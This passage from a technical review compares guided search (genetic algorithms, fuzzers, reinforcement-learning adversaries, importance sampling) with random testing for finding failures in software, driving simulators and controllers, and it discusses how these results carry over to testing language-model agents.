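The genetic algorithm covered 13% more of the branches with a slope to guide it than random search did, and 9% fewer of the flat branches. Among the covered branches, those with a slope outnumber the flat ones in both columns, so the conclusion that most branches offer no guidance depends on the 31% figure, which counts types of instruction.

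A flat score explains why the genetic algorithm did no better than random search on those branches, but not why it did worse. Shamshiri and colleagues suggest that it spent too much effort varying tests it already had, while random search kept producing new ones. Copying and recombining tests also took time, and random search executed 1.3 times as many statements in the same two minutes. Finally, the genetic algorithm returned only its best suite, which could miss branches that earlier suites had covered.

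More time helped the genetic algorithm a little. After ten minutes it covered 70% of branches, compared with 68.3% for random search. The number of classes on which the genetic algorithm did significantly worse than random search fell from 81 to 41.

### How an advantage disappears and comes back

An earlier study compared EvoSuite with Randoop, a separate random testing tool, and suggested that EvoSuite's genetic algorithm was much better. Shamshiri and colleagues attribute most of that gap to how the tools were built rather than to the search algorithm. Randoop, for example, has no seeding.

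The paper's results show how much seeding the random baseline can matter. Without seeding, random search covered 65.22% of branches. The genetic algorithm was significantly better than this weaker baseline on 233 classes and worse on 56. Compared with seeded random search, it was better on 122 and worse on 81. If the paper had reported only the first comparison, readers would have credited evolution with gains that came largely from copying constants out of the program.

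The guided method could also lose useful tests it had already found, but this was easy to fix. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018), in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, repeated the experiment on 975 classes with 100 runs per class, then gave the genetic algorithm an archive. The archive keeps every test that reaches a new branch, so the search can concentrate on the branches that remain. Without the archive, the genetic algorithm was significantly better than random search on 114 classes and significantly worse on 103. With it, the algorithm was significantly better on 163 and significantly worse on 75. However, on 67 classes the algorithm did significantly worse with the archive than without it, perhaps because reusing old tests made new ones less varied.

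Campos, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical evaluation of evolutionary algorithms for unit test suite generation*, found a larger advantage. They tested 13 evolutionary algorithms, all with archives, against two random methods. They chose complex classes, which averaged 259 branches, compared with 27 in the experiments above. The main comparison used 308 classes, one minute per run and 30 repetitions. One version had branch coverage as its only goal, and the other combined eight kinds of goal, including covering lines of code and triggering errors.

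| Study and guided method | Classes | Minutes per run | Repetitions | Guided | Random | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamshiri and colleagues, 2015, genetic algorithm | 978 | 2 | 50 | 67.84% | 67.94% | 0.51 |
| Shamshiri and colleagues, 2018, no archive | 975 | 2 | 100 | 69.10% | 68.76% | 0.51 |
| Campos and colleagues, branches only | 308 | 1 | 30 | 81% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Campos and colleagues, eight kinds of goal | 308 | 1 | 30 | 77% | 45% | 0.89 |

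The last two rows use the best-performing evolutionary algorithm among those that evolve whole test suites. DynaMOSA, which evolves single tests and treats every branch as a separate objective, did better still, scoring 82% on branches and 86% on all goals. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the first two rows, because Campos and colleagues measured coverage relative to the worst and best runs on each class, which makes the differences between methods look larger.

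They suspect that evolution did so much better in their study because of the archive and the harder classes. Both explanations are plausible, because the archive improved results even on the simpler classes, and simple classes leave little for any search to gain.

However, three of the 13 evolutionary algorithms covered fewer branches than random testing when branches were the only goal, with 61%, 62% and 67% against 69%. Unlike the random methods, the evolutionary algorithms also needed tuning, which took more than 17 days of computer time on a separate set of 34 classes.

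All three studies measured coverage rather than failures. A test has to run faulty code to expose the fault, but it can run that code without triggering a failure. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how closely coverage tracks a test suite's ability to find faults.

### When partial success is visible

Coverage-guided fuzzing can have a much larger advantage over random sampling, and it needs no measure of distance. Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed code. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries.

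Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time. An input with the correct first byte gets past the first check and runs new code. The fuzzer saves this input and starts changing the second byte. Each byte takes 256 random guesses on average, so all four take 1,024. At 1,000 runs a second, blind guessing takes about 50 days and guided search takes about one second.

This calculation assumes that the fuzzer is told which byte to change. If it picks a position at random in a 1,000-byte file, the average rises to about a million tries, still about 4,000 times fewer than blind guessing needs. The advantage is large because the fuzzer can find the four correct bytes one at a time instead of all at once.

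A small change to the program can remove the advantage. If the program compares all four bytes as a single number, every wrong input runs the same instructions, so coverage gives the fuzzer no guidance. A distance such as |a − b| would help, because it is smaller for closer guesses. If the four-byte code appears as a constant in the program, seeding can supply it immediately, and random testing with seeding does as well as any search. A comparison between guided search and random testing could therefore show a speed-up of several million times or none, depending on how the programmer wrote the check and whether the baseline had seeding.

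The experiment by Campos and colleagues comes close to isolating this mechanism by comparing two random methods. The first, random search, can make new tests by mutating archived tests that reached new code, as a fuzzer does, but it uses no crossover and does not select parents by fitness. The second, random testing, generates every test from scratch. Random search covered 73% of branches and random testing covered 69%, with an effect size of 0.64. With eight kinds of goal, the figures were 64% and 45%, with an effect size of 0.75. Reusing old tests may not explain the whole difference, because random search also draws whole suites at a time. Still, the gap is far smaller than in the four-byte example. Real classes contain many branches that a fresh random test reaches easily, and others that neither method can reach, such as those in a class that needed a valid MP3 file.

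When a program provides no slope for a search to follow, a tester can try to learn one. *NEUZZ* (2018) trains a neural network to predict which branches an input will reach. The network's predictions change smoothly even where changing one byte would abruptly change the program's behaviour, so the fuzzer can calculate which changes to an input should bring it closer to a given branch. Training takes time that an ordinary fuzzer would spend on more tests, so a fair comparison has to count that time. It should also include a version of the tool that makes the same number of changes without using the network's predictions. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) re-examines the claims for this technique.

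### The same number of faults, but different ones

A comparison with random testing also depends on how much the results of random testing vary between campaigns. Ciupa and colleagues tested 27 classes from a standard library for Eiffel, a language in which programmers write contracts, or conditions that each function must satisfy. A broken contract counts as a failure, so testing tools can detect failures automatically. The researchers ran 30 random campaigns of 90 minutes on each class, 1,215 hours in total.

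The campaigns produced more than six million failures. The researchers treated failures as the same fault if the same type of error came from the same function in the same class. This left roughly 1,070 faults, or about one for every 6,000 failures.

The number of faults found varied little between campaigns on the same class. After 15 minutes, the standard deviation was typically about 2% of the known faults in that class. The typical campaign had found 30% of those faults after 10 minutes and 38% after 90. Since the 30 campaigns together found all the known faults, different campaigns must have found different faults.

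In *Random Testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012) studied the same question mathematically, along with how long random testing takes to reach its targets and how it scales. They concluded that random testing is a viable choice in some practical situations. The number of faults found can be stable across campaigns even when the faults differ. Suppose an agent has 100 failure modes and each appears in 0.1% of random runs. A campaign of 500 runs finds any given mode with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, so it finds about 39 modes, with a standard deviation of about 5. Two campaigns have only about 15 modes in common.

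A list of failures that guided search found and random sampling missed is therefore weak evidence that guided search is better. In this example, a second random campaign would also find about 24 failure modes that the first one missed. A fair comparison needs several campaigns of each method, or at least a second random campaign to show how many new failures chance alone produces.

The time to the first failure varies much more, with a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. At θ = 2%, the average wait is 50 runs, but about one campaign in ten finds its first failure within five runs.

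Ciupa and colleagues also found that 30 three-minute campaigns together revealed considerably more faults than a typical single 90-minute campaign. They could not explain this. Their tool builds up a pool of objects and reuses them in later tests, so a fresh start may help it escape an unproductive pool, but the tool also restarted itself at irregular intervals during the long campaigns. The result is a reason for testers to try several short campaigns with different random seeds before running one long one.

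### What carries over to agents

The main objection to adaptive random testing largely disappears with agents, because their runs are slow. A campaign of 150 runs with ten candidates per run needs about 112,000 distances, which take under two minutes to compute at a millisecond each. If a language model takes a second to judge how different each pair of configurations is, the total is 31 hours, so the choice of distance still matters. The possible gain is also modest. At a failure rate of 2%, halving the wait for a first failure saves 25 runs, or about $5 to $90 at the airline agent's prices. That saving depends on the agent's failures being close together under the chosen distance.

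The copying and recombining that slowed the genetic algorithm is also negligible next to an agent run that lasts a minute.

Seeding applies directly to agent testing. A tester can take the dates, fare classes and limits from an agent's policy and tool descriptions and put them into the generator that guided search and random sampling share.

Branch coverage does not carry over to agents, so an archive would have to store configurations that lead to, for example, a new sequence of tool calls or a new kind of change to the database. This could help greatly if failures depend on several conditions. Suppose the airline agent issues a wrong refund only when four conditions hold, and each holds in one random configuration out of ten. Random sampling needs 10,000 runs on average. If the log shows when each condition is met, a search that finds and keeps one condition at a time needs about 40. But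 if the log shows only whether the refund was wrong, the search has no partial progress to save, as with the program that compares all four bytes at once.

An agent may produce a new sequence of tool calls only once, by chance, so a tester should also rerun a configuration before adding it to the archive.

Slow runs also limit how many tests are possible. A few hundred agent runs may correspond to the earliest part of a software testing campaign, when random tests are still finding easy targets. Shamshiri and colleagues suggest that developers start with random tests and switch to evolutionary search for the remaining branches, much like the hybrid that Böhme and Paul analysed. Campos and colleagues found that the best time to switch depends on the task. One of their algorithms starts close to random search and gradually narrows its focus. It did best without a focused phase when branches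 were the only goal, but with eight kinds of goal it did best when that phase began after a quarter of the search time.

Agent researchers will find it hard to repeat their experiments as many times as these studies did. Suppose a guided search halves the average number of runs needed to find a first failure, from 50 to 25. This number varies so much between campaigns that detecting the difference reliably, by the usual statistical standard, takes about 33 campaigns per method. That is about 2,500 runs of the airline agent in total, which would cost around $520 with DeepSeek V3 and $8,900 with Claude Opus 4.1.

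## Experiments on driving systems and learned controllers

Testing driving software in simulation resembles agent testing more closely than unit testing does. The software makes one decision after another, each decision changes the situation it faces next, and a single test can take minutes. Researchers have reported large gains from guided search on such software. Others later re-ran two of these comparisons and found that the simpler method had lost partly because of its setup.

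### An adversary that learns to cause crashes

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2023) introduced MORLOT, a method that trains an adversary to make a self-driving car break safety rules. The researchers tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using camera and laser-scanner data. At the time, TransFuser was the highest-ranked publicly available system on the leaderboard of CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The car followed a straight, left-turn or right-turn route, with another vehicle 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian on a footpath 20 metres away.

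At each step of the simulation, the adversary picks one of 17 small actions. It can change the other vehicle's throttle or steering, the pedestrian's speed or direction, or the rain, fog or light, or it can do nothing. The random baseline picks from the same 17 actions at random. A configuration is therefore a sequence of up to 2,500 actions. A simulation takes about five minutes, so a four-hour campaign can run about 48, similar to a small campaign on an agent.

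The car must follow six rules: stay in its lane, avoid the other vehicle, avoid the pedestrian, avoid static objects such as signs, reach its destination in time and obey traffic lights. MORLOT uses Q-learning, with one table per rule. Each table estimates the future reward of each action in every situation met so far. For most rules, the reward is 1 divided by the remaining distance to a violation, so it grows as the car nears one, and it jumps to a million when the car breaks the rule. The traffic-light rule gives no reward until the car breaks it.

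MORLOT works on whichever rule not yet broken had the highest reward at the previous step, and usually takes the action that looks best in that rule's table. To help it learn, some actions are random, and their share falls from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a campaign.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran ten campaigns per method on each route and counted how many of the six rules the car broke in each campaign. MORLOT beat random search with effect sizes of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94 on the three routes, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, did no better than random search, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn. The researchers attributed these results to the fact that MOSA and FITEST had to fix a whole sequence of actions before the car set off, while MORLOT could react at each step.

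Random search, MOSA and FITEST recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front in their combined 90 campaigns, while MORLOT recorded at least one in 22 of its 30 campaigns. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control that vehicle well enough to cause a crash.

### A setting that hid the baseline's crashes

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues re-ran MORLOT and random search with 20 four-hour campaigns per method on each route. They found that a setting in the published code, which controls how the program detects violations, had a default value that suited MORLOT but not the random baseline. The setting was not in the instructions at first.

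CARLA's sensors register a collision when the boxes around two objects touch, and the program writes each collision to a file. MORLOT read this file at every step. Under the default setting, the random baseline relied on the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Two cars that collide bumper to bumper have about a car's length between their centres, so the distance could stay above zero and the baseline would record no collision.

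Giamattei and colleagues ran the random baseline both ways. The table gives the average number of violations per campaign.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, setting corrected | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT seems to find three to five times as many violations as random search with the default setting. Once the setting was corrected, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many rules they broke or how early they broke them.

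The results for individual rules suggest the same cause. On the left turn, MORLOT caused an average of 9.60 collisions with the vehicle in front and the corrected baseline caused 9.20, while the default baseline recorded none. Detecting a missed destination requires no collision sensor, and the three results for that rule hardly differ (0.75, 0.65 and 0.75 on the straight route).

Giamattei and colleagues did not re-run MOSA or FITEST. Those methods also recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front, so the same setting may have affected them. Their poor results in the original study are therefore weak evidence against evolutionary search.

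The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. If the guided search checks the airline database after every tool call but the random baseline checks it only at the end of the conversation, a wrong refund that the agent later reverses would count as a failure for the guided search and a pass for the baseline. When a method finds exactly zero failures of a common type, there is good reason to check the oracle before crediting the search.

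### Why the adversary learned so little

A Q-table is useful only if situations recur, because otherwise the adversary can't use what it has learned. The original paper describes dividing the road into a grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place. But Giamattei and colleagues found that the code identified each situation by the continuous values of 19 variables, so a tiny change in any of them created a new situation. They also found that the number of situations in the table rose almost in proportion to the number of steps during the campaigns, which meant the adversary was nearly always in a situation it had not encountered before. Coarser rounding might not have solved this, since 19 variables with ten values each still combine in 10^19 ways.

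The rewards also misdirected MORLOT's search. After breaking the easiest rules, MORLOT tended to target collisions with static objects, because their average reward was the third highest of the five distance-based rewards. It used the rest of its budget on these collisions, but the car never hit a static object in any campaign. The reward for missing the destination began at its maximum and fell as the car drove on, almost regardless of what MORLOT did, so it gave little information about which actions helped.

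These rewards served as fitness scores but did not measure closeness to failure. A tester who scores an agent on several policy rules at once could have the same problem if the agent always seems close to breaking one rule but never does.

### A neural network in place of the table

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to give reinforcement learning a fairer test. They replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the reward of each action and can treat similar situations alike. They also had it look for violations of only one rule at a time, beginning with collisions with the vehicle in front.

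The network found about twice as many of these collisions as random search on the straight route and the right turn. On the straight route, it found its first one about an hour sooner on average. Q-learning with a table, given the same single rule, still did no better than random search, so simplifying the goal was not enough. The network's advantage seems to come from its ability to generalise.

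On the left turn, the network found significantly fewer collisions than random search. It was rewarded for getting close, so it had learned to steer the other vehicle back towards the tested car, which reduced the distance but seldom caused a crash on this route. Random search did well there because of the road layout. Only four of the 17 actions affect the other vehicle's movement, and opposite actions cancel out, so under random search the vehicle mostly drives straight ahead. On this route it then hits an obstacle at the start of the bend and stops partly in the lane, where the tested car runs into it. Random search found about 11 collisions per campaign on the left turn, about one on the straight route and fewer than one on the right turn.

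The researchers repeated the comparison for two more rules.

| Rule | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vehicle in front | Network better | Random better | Network better |
| Stay in the lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Random better | Network ahead, not quite significant | Random better |

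The network therefore did better than random search in two of the nine comparisons and worse in three, and the other four were inconclusive. Giamattei and colleagues see a pattern in which reinforcement learning helps when random search rarely finds violations. The pedestrian results fit this pattern. In the earlier experiment, random search averaged 3.85 and 3.10 pedestrian collisions on the two routes where it later beat the network, and 1.25 on the route where the network was ahead. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and it comes from one driving system on three routes.

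A plausible reason is that a learner has to use part of its budget for learning. In the tests with the vehicle in front, the network did no better than random search for about the first 50 minutes. This slow start matters little when violations are rare, because random search finds almost none in that time, but it finds many when violations are common.

An adversary for a language-model agent would probably need more runs to learn as much as one for a driving system. A simulated drive can provide up to 2,500 rewards to learn from, one per step, whereas a conversation with ten tool calls provides about ten.

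The extra collisions did not reveal a wider range of weaknesses either. On all three routes, TransFuser failed to avoid a vehicle that had stopped partly in its lane. The network usually stopped the vehicle there by driving it into a roadside obstacle.

### Fuzzing with and without a coverage model

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that keeps a two-legged robot walking. The tester chooses only the starting state, such as the shape of the ground, and then lets the controller run.

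MDPFuzz begins with a pool of random starting states. It measures how sensitive each one is by changing it slightly and checking how much the controller's total reward changes. It then repeatedly picks a state from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, mutates it and runs the controller. It records any failures. If the controller doesn't fail but earns less reward than before, MDPFuzz adds the mutated state to the pool. It also keeps a state if the run passed through unusual situations, which it identifies with the method's main new idea, a statistical coverage model of all the situations encountered so far.

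Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with an ablation that lacked the coverage model, and reported that the full method found more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found reasons in the published code to doubt this finding. The code included the ablation for only one of the four original test problems, and that version still calculated coverage but ignored the result. Since the original campaigns lasted a fixed number of hours, the lost time would have reduced the number of tests the ablation could run. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used such ablations, but they could not confirm it.

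They also found a bug in a problem where several controllers navigate together. The program saved the final state of a run instead of the initial state, so new tests began with controllers that had already failed or finished. These runs were likely to be very short.

After repairing the code, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the ablation beat the full method on three of the four problems. They then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three more problems and included random testing, which the original study had left out. This time every method had a budget of 5,000 tests, including those the fuzzers used to fill their pools.

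Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven problems and about the same number on the seventh. The ablation found at least as many failures as the full method on every problem, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more on CARLA. The coverage model also more than doubled the total running time on every problem except CARLA, where the simulation is slow. The researchers tried 20 combinations of the model's two main parameters, and none made it worth using.

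Guidance therefore helped in this study, but the useful part was the simple method of mutating sensitive states and keeping those that lower the reward. A controller trained by reinforcement learning comes with a reward that scores every run, including successful ones, and the fuzzers use it as a fitness score. The airline agent's oracle gives only a pass or fail, so a tester would have to build a similar score before expecting similar gains.

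The tie came on Lunar Lander, in which the controller has to land a spacecraft safely. Only about 0.5% of starting states lead to failure, which made this by far the hardest of the seven problems. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the methods tied because the failures were evenly spread, leaving the fuzzers no pattern to exploit. They ran the controller from four million evenly spaced starting states and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. Such clusters help a search only if its score and mutations lead it into them. The researchers had expected the fuzzers to exploit the clusters and did not establish why this didn't happen.

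### More failures per test, fewer tests per hour

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that random baselines were still often missing two years later. It compares random testing with five fuzzers, including an updated version of MDPFuzz, on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley; the walking robot (BipedalWalker); and CARLA. Each method ran for 12 hours with five random seeds.

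The researchers chose controllers that rarely fail. In 1,000 random tests, the failure rates were 1.1% on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. To exclude impossible configurations, they counted a crash only if a second, more reliable controller succeeded from the same starting state. Agent testers could similarly run a stronger agent on each failing configuration, though this would require extra runs.

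MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three problems. Random testing came second on MountainCar, with 5,731 crashes to MDPFuzz's 5,861, and on BipedalWalker, with 8,026 to 11,945. It came fourth of six methods on CARLA, with 157 to 291.

These totals combine two effects. A guided search may raise the share of tests that end in a crash, but it also takes time to choose each test. The next table separates these effects for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for crashes with different behaviours. The figures are calculated from the averages Kang and colleagues report, with random testing set to 1.

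| Problem and method | Crashes per test | Time per test | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, MDPFuzz | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| MountainCar, QDFuzz | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz | 1.84 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| BipedalWalker, QDFuzz | 3.08 | 3.37 | 0.91 |
| CARLA, MDPFuzz | 2.31 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| CARLA, QDFuzz | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

The total is the first column divided by the second, so guidance helps only when the first is larger, as the mathematical section showed. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz tripled the share of tests that crashed but found fewer crashes than random testing in the same amount of time, because each test took more than three times as long. If the researchers had given each method the same number of tests, QDFuzz would have found about three times as many crashes.

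As noted earlier, random testing depends on the failure rate, not on the size of the search space. On CARLA, where a configuration has 66 dimensions, 6.6% of random tests ended in a crash, close to the 7.2% failure rate measured beforehand. Kang and colleagues explain the CARLA result by saying that random testing becomes less effective in large search spaces, but their own figures seem to contradict this.

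The time spent on guidance counts when comparing guided search with random testing. A random test took about 0.07 seconds on MountainCar and 18 seconds on CARLA, so the time spent choosing a test mattered much less on CARLA. QDFuzz took 3.37 times as long per test as random testing on BipedalWalker, but only 1.09 times as long on CARLA. MDPFuzz also raised the crash rate by more on CARLA than on the other problems. Agent runs are even slower, so agent testing is closer to the CARLA case.

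### Many crashes, few kinds

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if they have different starting states or follow different paths. By that definition almost any two crashes are different, so they also grouped crashes by how the controller behaved. On CARLA, random testing found 157 crashes in an average of 6.2 groups, while MDPFuzz found 291 in only 2. A fuzzer that generates tests with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, found 188 crashes in 10.4 groups.

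BipedalWalker showed a smaller reversal, with 15.8 groups for random testing and 13 for MDPFuzz. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern when they plotted the failures from their own experiment. On CARLA and the navigation problem, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers found failures concentrated in clusters that random testing had covered less well. These plots reduce up to 406 dimensions to two, so they give only a rough picture.

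Retraining on more crashes did not always repair the robot better. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on each method's crashes and then ran all six methods on it again. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early if it resembles previous ones, had found only 85 crashes, the fewest of any method. Retraining on those crashes reduced the number that every method found, by between 2% and 80%. Retraining on QDFuzz's 2,418 crashes reduced the number that QDFuzz found by 41.5%, but random testing then found 15% more than before and MDPFuzz 31% more.

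These results do not show that SeqDivFuzz made the robot safer in ordinary use. After retraining, the robot still failed on 1.6% of the 1,000 random configurations. Estimating such rates precisely when failures are rare requires other methods, which the next section describes.

The goal of a search can also limit the variety of failures it finds. Many driving tests optimise several scores at once, such as how close the car comes to a pedestrian and how fast it is going. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Pareto optimisation looks for the configurations that no other dominates, called the Pareto front.

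Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, examine whether Pareto optimization suits testers who want failures from the whole failing region, not just one part of it. An invented example shows why it might not. Suppose a test fails whenever the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. A pass at 40 centimetres and 50 km/h dominates one at 60 centimetres and 40 km/h, so the second is not on the Pareto front, even though it is also a failure and may have a different cause. A search could therefore find the whole front and still leave most of the failing region unexplored, while random sampling would at least scatter tests across that region.

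Pareto optimisation can do much better than random sampling when the goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of optimal trade-offs between objectives. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that damage a system's performance as much as possible while changing its input as little as possible. On a measure of how quickly each method recovered the front, it scored 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search that repeatedly moved to the best neighbouring combination. This advantage appeared on a broad front, where many trade-offs were optimal. A tester who wants a list of failure modes rather than the best trade-offs would need a different measure.

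### How much repeated campaigns disagree

In the CARLA experiment by Kang and colleagues, the number of crashes varied much more between campaigns for guided search than for random testing. The standard deviation was 4.5% of the average for random testing, 55% for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz. This may be because a guided search builds on what it happens to find early.

With only five campaigns per method, the gap of 134 crashes between MDPFuzz and random testing on CARLA is about 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. Kang and colleagues do report a significant advantage for MDPFuzz, but for the three problems together. Variation between campaigns also matters to a team that can run only one, since an unlucky guided campaign may find fewer crashes than a typical random one.

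Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that other vehicles in the CARLA simulator turn in random directions at junctions, and that testers cannot control this. The same configuration can therefore end in a crash on one run and not on the next, as with a language-model agent. A second controller does not fully solve this problem. If the tested car crashed because another vehicle made an unlucky turn, the second controller may succeed only because the traffic was different. Rerunning the original controller from the same starting state would show how often the crash recurs.

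This variation may explain a contradiction in the MDPFuzz replication. On CARLA, the full method beat the ablation when Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the repaired original code, but lost to it when they ran their own version. The two experiments also differed in whether they limited time or the number of tests. Each used only three campaigns per method on CARLA, too few to tell which difference mattered.

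More repetitions would help, but simulation makes them slow. The deep Q-network's lead in pedestrian collisions on the left turn narrowly missed statistical significance after 20 campaigns. Giamattei and colleagues calculated that a reliable test would need about 140. At four hours per campaign, running both methods that many times would take about 1,120 hours for one rule on one route.

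## Estimating very rare failures in simulation

The driving campaigns above counted failures. Random sampling can also measure the failure rate in a reasonable number of runs, unless failures are very rare. Rare-event simulation is the branch of statistics that deals with very small probabilities. Its guided methods sometimes need hundreds or thousands of times fewer runs than random sampling.

### What a rate costs

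If each run fails with probability θ, the share of failures in n random runs has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For small θ, the relative error (the standard error divided by θ) is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 100/θ runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a relative error of ε takes about 1/(θε²) runs, so halving the error takes four times as many.

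| Failure rate θ | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Runs to estimate θ within 10% | Cost of the estimate for the airline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 4,900 | $1,050 to $17,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 | $21,400 to $361,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 million | $2.1 million to $36 million |

A rough estimate takes far fewer runs. Estimating the failure rate θ to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, takes roughly 6/θ runs, or 600,000 when θ is 1 in 100,000. Comparing two small rates is harder. Zhong and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver.

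### Drawing failures on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing configurations from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. The tester then gives each result a weight:

weight = probability of the configuration in normal use / probability of the configuration under the proposal.

The estimate of θ is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

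Suppose one airline conversation in 1,000 has a timeout during payment, and in 1% of those conversations the agent charges the customer twice. If the agent never fails otherwise, θ is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The tester draws half the configurations from conversations with such a timeout and half from the rest. Timeouts are now 500 times as common as in normal use, so each conversation with one gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The other conversations are about half as common as usual, so each gets a weight of about 2.

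In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have a timeout and about 50 of those fail. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. Its standard error is 14%, and random sampling would need 5 million runs to match that.

An ideal proposal would draw only failing configurations, in proportion to how common they are in normal use. Every weight would then equal θ, so a single run would give θ exactly. But O'Kelly and colleagues point out that building this proposal requires already knowing θ.

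The ideal proposal is different for an agent that can pass and fail on the same configuration. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it multiplies each configuration's normal probability by the square root of its chance of failing. If two requests are equally common and one is four times as likely to fail, the tester draws that one twice as often. Running the most failure-prone configuration repeatedly is better for finding a single failure quickly, but useless for estimating a rate, because the estimate has to include failures of every kind.

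### When the proposal misses a failure region

Now suppose the airline agent has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. In one conversation in 1,000, the customer asks for a refund to an expired card, and the agent gets 3% of these requests wrong. The true failure rate is then 4 in 100,000, and the second weakness causes three quarters of the failures.

The proposal from the example still draws expired cards, but only about five times in 10,000 runs. There is an 86% chance that none of these runs fails, in which case the tester reports a rate of about 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the true value. The standard error of that estimate is 14%, too small to reveal the problem. If one of these runs does fail, it has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a timeout failure, and the estimate rises to about 21 in 100,000, about five times the true value.

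The method is unbiased because the average estimate over many campaigns would still be correct, but nearly every campaign's estimate is badly wrong. If the proposal never drew an expired card, the average would be wrong too, and more runs would not help.

As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary random-sampling estimator alongside the guided one, and using the random estimate if it finds at least several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as random sampling alone. It would not help in the example above, because 10,000 random runs would probably find no failures.

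### Reaching rare failures in stages

The tester in the example knew that timeouts were dangerous. The cross-entropy method can find a proposal without that knowledge, given a score that measures danger. It runs a batch of configurations, keeps the most dangerous (say, the worst 1%), and shifts the proposal towards them. After several rounds, the tester draws a fresh sample from the best proposal and weights the results as before.

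Splitting treats a rare failure as a series of less rare steps. Suppose a run must pass through five levels of danger to crash, and one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The crash rate is then 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The program starts 1,000 runs, copies those that reach the first level until it has 1,000 again, and continues each copy with fresh randomness. After five levels it has simulated at most 5,000 runs. If the results at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the crash rate. Random sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to be that precise. In practice, copies of the same run resemble each other, so the error is larger.

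Both methods need a fitness score, which a pass-or-fail oracle like the airline agent's doesn't provide. Uesato and colleagues decided against the cross-entropy method for this reason.

### Experiments on robots and cars

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead taught a neural network to predict failure from the starting configuration. They used records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed often. The method works only if the finished agent still fails in similar ways.

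The experiments used a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid robot, which fails if it falls over. For each run, the search program draws 1,000 random tracks for the car or 10,000 random starting poses for the robot, and simulates only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. For the median of five cars, finding a failure took 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random sampling. For the median robot, it took 33 runs, compared with 110,000.

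The gains were much smaller for estimating the failure rate. Estimating it to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the robot. Uesato and colleagues knew the true rates from 5 million random runs of the car and 20 million of the robot, so they could check that their estimates did not miss a large share of the failures.

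O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a car driving among five others on a simulated 2 km stretch of a Californian highway. They built the distribution of normal traffic conditions from recorded traffic and scored danger by the shortest time to a collision during each run. They report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as in the same number of random runs. The advantage grew as the events became rarer, and the method was no more precise than random sampling for the most common events they tabulated.

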